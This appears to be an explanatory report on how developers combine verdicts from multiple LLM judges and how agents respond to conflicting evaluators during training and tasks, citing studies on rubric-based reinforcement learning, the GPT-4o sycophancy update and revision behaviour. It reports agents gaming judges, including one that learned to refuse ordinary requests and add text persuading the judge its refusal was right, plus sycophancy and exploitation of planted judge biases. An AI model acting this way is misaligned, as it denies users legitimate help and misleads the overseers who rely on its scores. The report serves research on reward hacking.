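Arrow's conditions also don't cover accuracy. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a dose is safe, a developer needs to know how often a voting rule produces it.

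### Removing cycles before training

A single judge can also produce a cycle when it compares answers two at a time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, tested several LLM judges on sets of answers and found cycles in 4.9% of the sets on average, and in 6.7% for the worst judge. They propose removing the cycles before the verdicts reach the training algorithm:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. The program draws an arrow from each winner to the loser, and no arrow for a tie.
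2. The program finds the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and deletes them. For up to ten responses it can try every possibility, and for larger groups it uses an approximation.
3. Each response's score is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the remaining arrows.
4. The training algorithm turns the scores into advantages as usual.

In a three-way cycle, deleting any one verdict breaks the cycle. If the program deletes the verdict that C beats A, the scores are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. If it deletes the verdict that A beats B, then B comes first and A last. There is no basis in the verdicts for preferring either result, so the program can create a ranking that the judge's verdicts don't support. The choice is less arbitrary in larger groups, where one verdict may belong to several cycles.

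Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, the model scored 49.0 before training, 51.4 after training on ordinary win rates, and 52.7 after training with the cycles removed. Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, scored 51.8 with win rates and 52.3 with the cycles removed, but on a writing test it did slightly better with win rates.

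They also compared ways of handling the cycles. Deleting the fewest verdicts gave 52.7, breaking cycles at random 51.6, leaving them in place 51.2, and reversing verdicts instead of deleting them 51.0. These results favour the method, but the differences are small. Some of the difference may be luck, because each score is the highest a model reached at any point in two training runs.

There is less evidence that the cycles themselves do much harm. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, training on ordinary win rates scored 51.4 with the fewest cycles (2.3% of sets) and 51.0 with the most (6.7%). A developer who chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would also have chosen the least accurate one, at 76.8% compared with 85.7% for the prompt with the most.

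A developer could apply the same procedure to a panel's majority verdicts, though *Taming the Judge* doesn't test this. A cycle in those verdicts may come from three consistent judges with different priorities, in which case deleting a majority verdict would overrule two of them.

### Estimating how much each vote should count

Majority voting treats all judges as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the model as estimating how common each true label is and how often each judge gives each verdict for each true label. The calculation typically starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers and uses them to estimate the judges' error rates. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop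 changing much.

Suppose half of all answers are unsafe. Judge 1 flags 90% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, while judges 2 and 3 each flag 60% of unsafe answers and 40% of safe ones. Judge 1 flags an answer and the others pass it. The odds that it is unsafe are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The model therefore gives an 80% probability that the answer is unsafe, although the majority passed it.

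The calculation assumes that, for answers with the same true label, one judge's mistakes don't make another's more likely. If two judges tend to make the same errors, Dawid and Skene's model can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that the assumption suits LLM judges poorly, because they share training data, designs and prompts, and proposes a model that accounts for dependence between judges.

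Kohli tested the model on a panel of nine LLM judges. In three of the test sets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the judges decide how sentences relate to one another, and the correct answer is the majority label of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
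| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Neither form of weighting improved much on a simple majority, even though the accuracy weights used the correct answers to other items. The best single judge did better on three of the four sets, but a developer also needs labelled answers to identify it. A developer who has those labels could choose the panel's members instead of only reweighting their votes. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled set to drop judges that add no new information and to call specialists only for cases where they help.

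Developers can also weight rules instead of judges. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had Llama3-70B rate responses on ten safety rules, then trained a reward model to reproduce the ratings. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is highest when a rule uses every score equally often and zero when every response gets the same score. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred, with correlations from −0.84 to −0.96. The method therefore gives them less weight:

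weight of a rule = exp(−entropy / 2) / sum of the same expression over all rules

The resulting reward model chose the right response in 88.5% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, compared with 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On requests that a model should answer, the reward model was right 72.4% of the time, while GPT-4o as a judge was right 95.6% of the time.

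A rule with low entropy isn't necessarily informative. A rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and gets the greatest weight, even though it can't distinguish any two responses. Li and colleagues found a strong pattern across ten rules, but a developer with different rules would need to check that it holds. The weights also don't show how important a rule is, so a developer who considers one critical still has to set its priority separately.

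If the judges use different rubrics, a developer can train a model to combine their scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges with rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness. They measured each method by R², the share of the variation in the target scores that the method predicts. A small neural network reached 0.578, a linear regression 0.544, the rescaled mean of all ten judges 0.498, and the best single judge 0.353. The linear regression therefore achieved more than half of the neural network's improvement over the mean.

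The target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the results don't show how well the method predicts real people's preferences. Each answer's target was the score from one randomly chosen character. When the researchers used the average of all 14 instead, R² rose to about 0.69, partly because averaging removed disagreements that no combination of the judges' scores could predict.

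The harmlessness judge was among the judges that contributed least to the predictions. A learned rule weights judges by how much they help predict its targets, so if the people or models that supply those targets rarely consider safety, a safety judge may get little or no weight. Sprejer and colleagues warn developers to check for this before removing judges that seem redundant.

### Unanimous failures at MagicSchool

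MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses a unanimity rule to limit false alarms. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe 21 evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress or giving too much praise. Their flags go to analysts who decide whether to change the product. Over six months, the evaluators reported about 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of them.

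The team turned most evaluators into panels. Each panel runs one judge with one rubric three to five times and flags an answer only if every run fails it. It stops as soon as one run passes the answer, which keeps costs low. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and made many of the rubrics more lenient, for instance by telling the judge to pass an answer if it was debatable whether the answer failed.

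In tests on 2,482 artificial cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags before the changes and 88 after. Confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43, so precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. On a separate set of 570 severe failures, every evaluator caught all of its cases after the changes, whereas some had previously missed up to a quarter.

Panels can explain only a small part of this. When the team kept the rubrics fixed and increased the number of runs from one to three for three safety-related evaluators, flags fell by about 40%. If panels had reduced the total number of flags by the same proportion and kept every confirmed failure, precision would have been only about 1%. Panels also can't explain the extra confirmed failures, because requiring a fail verdict from more runs can only remove flags.

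Five of the evaluators don't use panels. One of them checks whether the language suits the student's grade. Changing only the rubric and the judge model reduced its flag rate from 11.28% of cases to zero. Two others, which detect cut-off and badly formed answers, produced 30 of the 43 confirmed failures. The remaining 19 evaluators produced 58 flags, of which 13 were correct, a precision of 22%.

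The effects of the new models and the new rubrics are harder to separate. The evaluator for badly formed answers still used one run and had none of the standard softening, yet its flag rate fell from 1.97% to 0.64% after a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. This suggests that the new model helped, although the team also added stricter wording to nine unnamed evaluators. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement to the rubrics, based on their records of each revision, but they did not test every combination of the three changes.

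The softened rubrics also changed what counted as a failure. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail an answer for three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must be unambiguous and dominate the answer. Some of the missing flags may therefore be milder failures that no longer count, and a test set of severe cases can't show how many. The improvement may also be smaller on new cases, because the team refined the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, and checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

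## What does an agent learn when its evaluators conflict during training?

Training uses the same rule to combine the evaluators' feedback into a single reward for each of many thousands of responses, and the agent changes in whatever way raises that reward. If one evaluator is easier to satisfy than the rest, or has more influence than the developer realised, the agent's behaviour drifts towards what that evaluator rewards.

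### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

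OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

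Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. The new ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.2, and a second change favours it by 0.15. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher and training reinforces it, although nobody has altered the primary reward.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, say what the primary signal consists of, or report a training run without the user ratings. Its explanation, which it calls an early assessment, is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much of the change came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead.

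The evaluations also conflicted before the release. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

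The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's trials of this kind count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the model was partly being tested on the same kind of signal it had just been trained to earn. The testers' impressions were vaguer but had not been part of the reward. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

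### The same rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how a training judge affects an agent. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. Within each pair, the copies differed only in which judge applied the rubrics, GPT-4o-mini or the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

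Reward hacking means raising the score from the training evaluator without doing the intended task better. To detect it, the researchers used a panel that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that the agent's answer now passed them but had not passed at the previous check. They then calculated:

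exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel of three rejects four of them, the rate of wrong credits is 40%. A credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count as wrong, so the measure is conservative.

| Prompts | Training judge | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
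|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The agents trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved at first. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Larger agents, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but their share of wrong credits rose by about the same 25 points.

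The way the measure works may explain part of that climb. Once an agent stops making real improvements, a larger share of its new credits comes from the judge's random mistakes, even if the agent isn't exploiting them. Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers graded with a different model, are separate evidence of a decline. The medical agent trained by GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained by GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues say the first agent lost a quarter of its gain, but their published scores imply about a fifth.

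The panel is not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 74.5 to 76.3. Some of the credits counted as wrong under the stronger judge may therefore have been correct. The contrast between the two training judges is more reliable than the exact rate for either.

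The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by type, using language models for the classification:

- In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited a claim or an explanation that the answer never stated.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

For example, a paracetamol rubric might require both a warning against taking other medicines that contain the drug and an explanation of the risk. A judge that passes an answer containing only the warning makes the first kind of mistake. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training.

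Three frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training, so the researchers also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the agent's prompt, had it write ten answers, and measured how probable the agent found those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the agent learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of each run, so it gave no signal to stop.

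Stopping early gained little in the three medical runs with GPT-4o-mini where the researchers measured it. Choosing the version with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score, while choosing by the gap lost at most 0.13. The gap also treats answers written with the rubric as the target, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

### What a stronger judge cannot fix

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a fault when they compared the medical agent trained by GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it.

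The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities, and the answers overall, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained agent's answers were nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. They also contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. As answers to the same prompt included more of the content the rubric required, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims did not.

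The rubrics encouraged this because criteria that rewarded an answer for including something had 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the agent met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of error and unwanted-content criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes about the criteria in the rubric, but it cannot score a quality that the rubric leaves out. Suppose a rubric for a question about paracetamol has criteria for the dose, the warning about other medicines, and advice on when to see a doctor. Even a perfect judge would have to give full marks to an answer that includes all three and then adds a page about the drug's history with two false statements. The agent loses no marks for false or irrelevant material until someone adds a criterion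 that penalises it.

Ratings fell much less with the stronger judge. Training with GPT-4o-mini lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Judge error therefore seems to have caused more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Even with the stronger judge, the loss in science was large enough that the untrained model won most comparisons.

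The judges that worked without the rubric were still prompted to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions favour the untrained model, and no people compared the answers to check the result. The explanation about inclusion criteria is also untested, because nobody trained an agent on the same rubrics with more weight on errors.

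The HealthBench results don't settle the question. On its prompts, the same agent's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in this rating, because the agent never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them. The experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some support of a different kind, since a different aggregation rule recovered part of the lost quality without any change to the criteria.

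### When the checking judge is misled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it gives a score can prevent reward hacking. The checking judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was the stronger training judge in the previous experiment. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used those scores to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the checking judge's reasoning. The researchers then used each smaller judge to train agents, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the agents' answers.

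| Training judge | Agreement with the checking judge (alpha) | Checking judge's scores during agent training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |

How closely a judge agreed with the checking judge on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most closely, yet agents learned to exploit it. Agents learned to exploit every judge that skipped reasoning, although this took longer with larger judges. Among the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, those that had learned to reason at greater length produced agents that scored better with the checking judge.

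When the researchers read the answers, they found that the agent based on Llama-3.1-8B had started refusing ordinary requests and adding text designed to convince a judge that the refusal was correct. It did this consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores, even after several rewrites of its instructions aimed at this behaviour.

The same agent also did well on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. It scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but another Llama agent, which the researchers trained with similar methods and a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2%. Agents based on two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

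The reasoning judges may have inherited the checking judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the same answer could mislead both. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the result for the judge that learned to reason without imitation. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 also come from the same company. The panel in the rubric experiment used models from three companies, which should make a shared weakness less likely. But the comparison between that panel and human experts used answers from older models that had not been trained against any of these judges.

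### Weights that favour refusing or acting

Conflicts can also arise when the evaluators make few mistakes. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use software tools safely. Programs carry out every check used in the reward except refusal detection, which uses a language model. The checks fall into four groups: which tools the agent uses, what data it passes to them, whether its reply is safe, and whether it completes the task. Each group is scored from −1 (no criteria met) to 1 (all criteria met). The reward is a weighted average of these scores, with weights that depend on the type of request.

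The last two columns of the table show how two invented responses score under the published weights. In the first response, the agent refuses, which meets every safety criterion and no helpfulness criterion. In the second, it completes the task but fails every criterion for tool use.

| Request | Tool use | Tool data | Reply | Helpfulness | Reward for refusing | Reward for unsafe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
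| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.33 | 0.78 |

A sensitive request is legitimate but risky, such as asking an agent to clear unnecessary files. For these requests, the two responses earn the same reward because tool use and helpfulness have equal weights. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 2.5 to 3 would give the unsafe completion a reward of 0.44 and the other response 0.33. A safe completion would earn 1.00, but training can reinforce it only if the agent produces one. The real rewards vary more because a rubric can require a tool call or impose an extra penalty for breaking a strict rule.

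Loye and colleagues tested each group by retraining Qwen3-8B without it. They measured safety as 100 minus the average risk score on four benchmarks, and utility as how accurately the agent calls functions.

| Group removed | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Reply | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool use | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool data | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

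Without the helpfulness criteria, the agent became a little safer and less useful, as the weights would suggest. Less intuitively, removing a group of safety criteria for tool data also made the agent safer. Loye and colleagues suggest that the agent completed tasks less reliably because it had less guidance on what to pass to its tools. Using its tools badly may also have limited the damage it could do with them.

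These results don't show how an agent responds to small changes in the weights. When a language model chose the weights for each task, safety differed from the fixed-weight results by at most 3.0 points and utility by at most 1.0. The utility benchmark also measures correct function calls, so it measures unnecessary refusals only indirectly. The mix of training data matters too, because 2,000 of the 2,353 training requests were harmful, and helpfulness has no weight on harmful requests.

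A reward that covers only safety can even make an agent unusable. When the researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model, its average risk score fell from 37.1 to 20.7, but its utility fell from 68.4 to zero. In all three attempts, it repeated text or failed to call tools. On the safety benchmarks alone, it still looked better than the version trained with the four-part reward, which had a risk score of 28.2 and a utility of 71.0.

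### Which errors an agent learns to exploit

Judges make mistakes in every training run, and most of these mistakes don't become behaviour. In Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the main distinction is between random errors and errors that depend on some feature of the response. For random errors on a pass/fail reward:

average reward = false-pass rate + (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate) × true reward

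If a judge passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9. The agent therefore still learns to favour right answers, though usually more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

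Errors that an agent can trigger on purpose are far more harmful. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly passed any answer that contained a particular word. The agent's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When another trigger worked only half the time, the agent didn't exploit it. In a separate study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Agents began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two.

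Training can reinforce a behaviour that evaluators overrate only if the agent produces it often enough. Language models already flatter users, add loosely relevant facts and refuse requests before this training begins, and each of these can raise a score with less effort than a better answer. This helps to explain why agents drift towards the feedback that is easier to satisfy.

A gain under one judge is weak evidence of improvement. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the agent's own responses at the start and end of training, and reporting a more trusted score alongside the training reward. A judge's accuracy before training is only a rough guide. In one of the studies they review, judges that were 81% accurate or less made the agent worse, and those that were 92% accurate or more improved it. In the rubric experiment, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical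 criteria, and its agent improved and then declined.

If the reward weights give a refusal and an unsafe completion the same reward, the agent may move towards either one, even when a judge describes both responses correctly. Better checking does not resolve this trade-off, so the developer has to change the weights or add a gate.

The evidence for these patterns comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train an agent, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results, including those on rubrics, depend on a single training run. Gupta and Joshi also found no training experiments with two recent methods for combining verdicts when judges make the same mistakes, so it is unclear whether a panel combined in either way would be harder to exploit than one good judge if it supplied the reward.

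## What does an agent do when conflicting feedback arrives during a task?

During a task, the agent reads separate comments from its evaluators before revising its work, so it can act on one comment and question another. In the paracetamol example, it might add the missing warning, and an evaluator may complain about length in the next review. If it cuts the warning to save space, it will get the safety complaint again.

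### Fixing one check and breaking another

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) looked for this pattern in code that sets up cloud services. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote code for 458 tasks under several prompts and settings. A program called Checkov tested each version against security rules. The model then read a summary of the errors and tried again, up to five times. Agyekum and Santos followed 30 checks through 5,968 runs and counted a break whenever a check that had passed failed in the next version.

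By their broader count, 13.8% of runs contained a break, as did 24.8% of the revisions that had results before and after. But one check can apply to several parts of the code, such as two storage buckets that should be encrypted. The broader count records a break if both buckets are encrypted and the next version leaves one unencrypted. It also records one if only the first bucket is encrypted in both versions, even though nothing has changed. A stricter count, which requires the check to pass everywhere before the revision and fail everywhere after it, lowers the rates to 3.3% of runs and 5.2% of revisions. But it misses the bucket that lost its encryption, so the true rates probably lie in between.

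By the broader count, 36.6% of the broken checks passed again later in the run, usually after the next revision. By the stricter count, 44.0% did.

Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of runs had a check that passed, failed and passed again, or failed, passed and failed again. The three checks that did this most often all concerned access permissions, and the researchers suggest that the models cycled between versions that satisfied different subsets of the checks. The 28.5% is hard to reconcile with the 13.8%, since both patterns include a change from pass to fail. The count of cycles may include changes across versions that Checkov could not read, but they don't explain the difference, so the true share of runs that cycled is uncertain.

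Most breaks came with large rewrites. In 79.0% of the revisions with a break, the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks of code. These revisions changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. The feedback listed only the failed checks, so the model had no warning against breaking the ones that had passed.

### Checks that conflict and checks the agent failed to meet together

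Two checks conflict only if no version of the work can pass both, so a cycle alone does not prove a conflict. If some version can pass both, the agent has failed to find it, and clearer feedback or a more capable model may help. The three permission checks all restrict what an account may do, so a narrow enough set of permissions could probably pass all of them. Agyekum and Santos did not test this. They also used models available in late 2024, and newer ones may be better at preserving what already works.

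A developer can show that checks are compatible by producing one version that passes them all. Failing to produce one is weaker evidence that they conflict, unless the rules make such a version impossible, as the safety and brevity criteria do in the paracetamol example. If the agent instead deletes the eight-tablet limit while adding the warning, the accuracy judge will object in place of the safety judge, but a single answer could satisfy both.

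*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes a way to tell whether an agent failed because of bad feedback or bad revision. Programs report every remaining violation, using the same fixed rules that decide whether the agent has succeeded. If the rules are compatible and the agent still fails, the cause is how it revised the work.

Revision can also improve one quality while worsening another when there is only one critic. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), a small model, Llama 3 8B, revised its list of a paper's limitations after reading a judge's critique. A measure of precision rose by 8.18 points, but coverage of the known limitations fell by 12.62. The researchers think the critique led the model to refine its existing points instead of looking for new ones.

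### Giving way to mistaken criticism

An agent that obeys every comment will damage correct work whenever a reviewer is wrong, and one that learned to flatter users in training may be especially likely to do so. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls this a false reversal: the work met a requirement, the criticism was mistaken, and the revised work no longer meets the requirement. In a successful correction, the work failed a requirement, the criticism was valid, and the revised work meets it. Bui combines the two rates:

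balanced accuracy = [(1 − false-reversal rate) + successful-correction rate] / 2

If an agent leaves correct work intact after 70% of mistaken complaints and fixes the fault after 80% of valid ones, its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.75. An agent that ignores all feedback keeps all its correct work but fixes no faults, so it scores 0.5.

An agent with rates of 0.1 and 0.6 would also score 0.75, although it makes different mistakes. Bui gives a second formula that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. If the penalty is 3 for breaking correct work and 1 for missing a fault, the first agent's average penalty is (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2) / 2, or 0.55. The second agent's is (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4) / 2, or 0.35.

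Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, asks the agent to write a private record before it reads the feedback. The record lists the agent's main claims about its work, the evidence for each, and its confidence from 0 to 1. The agent then follows a rule:

| Confidence in the challenged claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Test the reported fault and revise only if the test confirms it |
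| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before editing | Fix that part and leave the rest alone |

In one experiment, five Gemini models each received 15 correct reports or calculations paired with mistaken complaints, and five flawed ones paired with valid corrections. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | False reversals (of 75) | Successful corrections (of 25) | Balanced accuracy |
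|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Record written after reading the feedback | 34 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Record written before reading the feedback | 9 | 23 | 0.90 |

The timing of the record clearly mattered, but simply telling the agent to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence may achieve most of the same benefit. In a separate comparison on these reports, the instruction alone cut false reversals from 35 of 75 to 4, and the full method cut them to zero. On 476 exam questions, where half the hints were valid and half mistaken, the full method beat the instruction by only 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points in balanced accuracy.

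Agents that resist mistaken complaints may also resist valid ones. In another test, four models submitted software patches, received a complaint about one requirement, and could revise. Hidden tests determined whether each complaint was valid. With the full method, Gemini 3.8 Flash's false-reversal rate fell from 16.7% to zero, but it made no edits after 38.5% of valid complaints, up from 16.7%. That share also rose for the other three models. The share of final patches that passed rose for three models and fell for the fourth.

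Bui also tested feedback that was half mistaken complaints and half valid bug reports, given while the agent was still coding. In this test, the agent wrote a record only when it was unsure of its work. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of successful corrections rose from 52.2% to 73.9%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.735 to 0.837. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, successful corrections fell from 50% to zero, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.464. All four models in the test completed fewer tasks with the method than without it. The samples were small, the user was another language model, and Bui, who works at Google, tested only Gemini models.

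### Ignoring sound criticism

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often left their answers unchanged after correct criticism. It compared two ways of organising agents on 4,181 competition maths problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a planner breaks the problem into steps, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends comments back. In the second, three agents discuss a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

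| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but its criticism had less effect. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the system still submitted the old one. The same arrangement also kept mistaken criticism from changing correct answers.

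Part of the difference comes from the rules of each arrangement. A disputed answer can rarely go forward unchanged when three agents must all approve it, so the 93.5% reflects both that rule and how the model responds to criticism. The shared discussion also used about 54% more tokens. In a smaller test with another model, Gemma 3 27B, useful criticism changed the next answer 9.2% of the time with a separate reviewer and 74.2% with shared discussion. The overall ranking of the arrangements changed, though.

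Yang and colleagues then tried two ways to make the executor pay more attention to the reviewer. In the original version, useful criticism changed the executor's next answer 33.6% of the time. When they required the executor to acknowledge each criticism in writing, that rate fell to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could meet the requirement by acknowledging a comment and keeping its answer. When they placed the comments directly in the executor's working context, it solved 86.3% of the problems, slightly more than in the original version, even though useful criticism changed its answer less often, 22.7% of the time.

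### Why a second reviewer did not help

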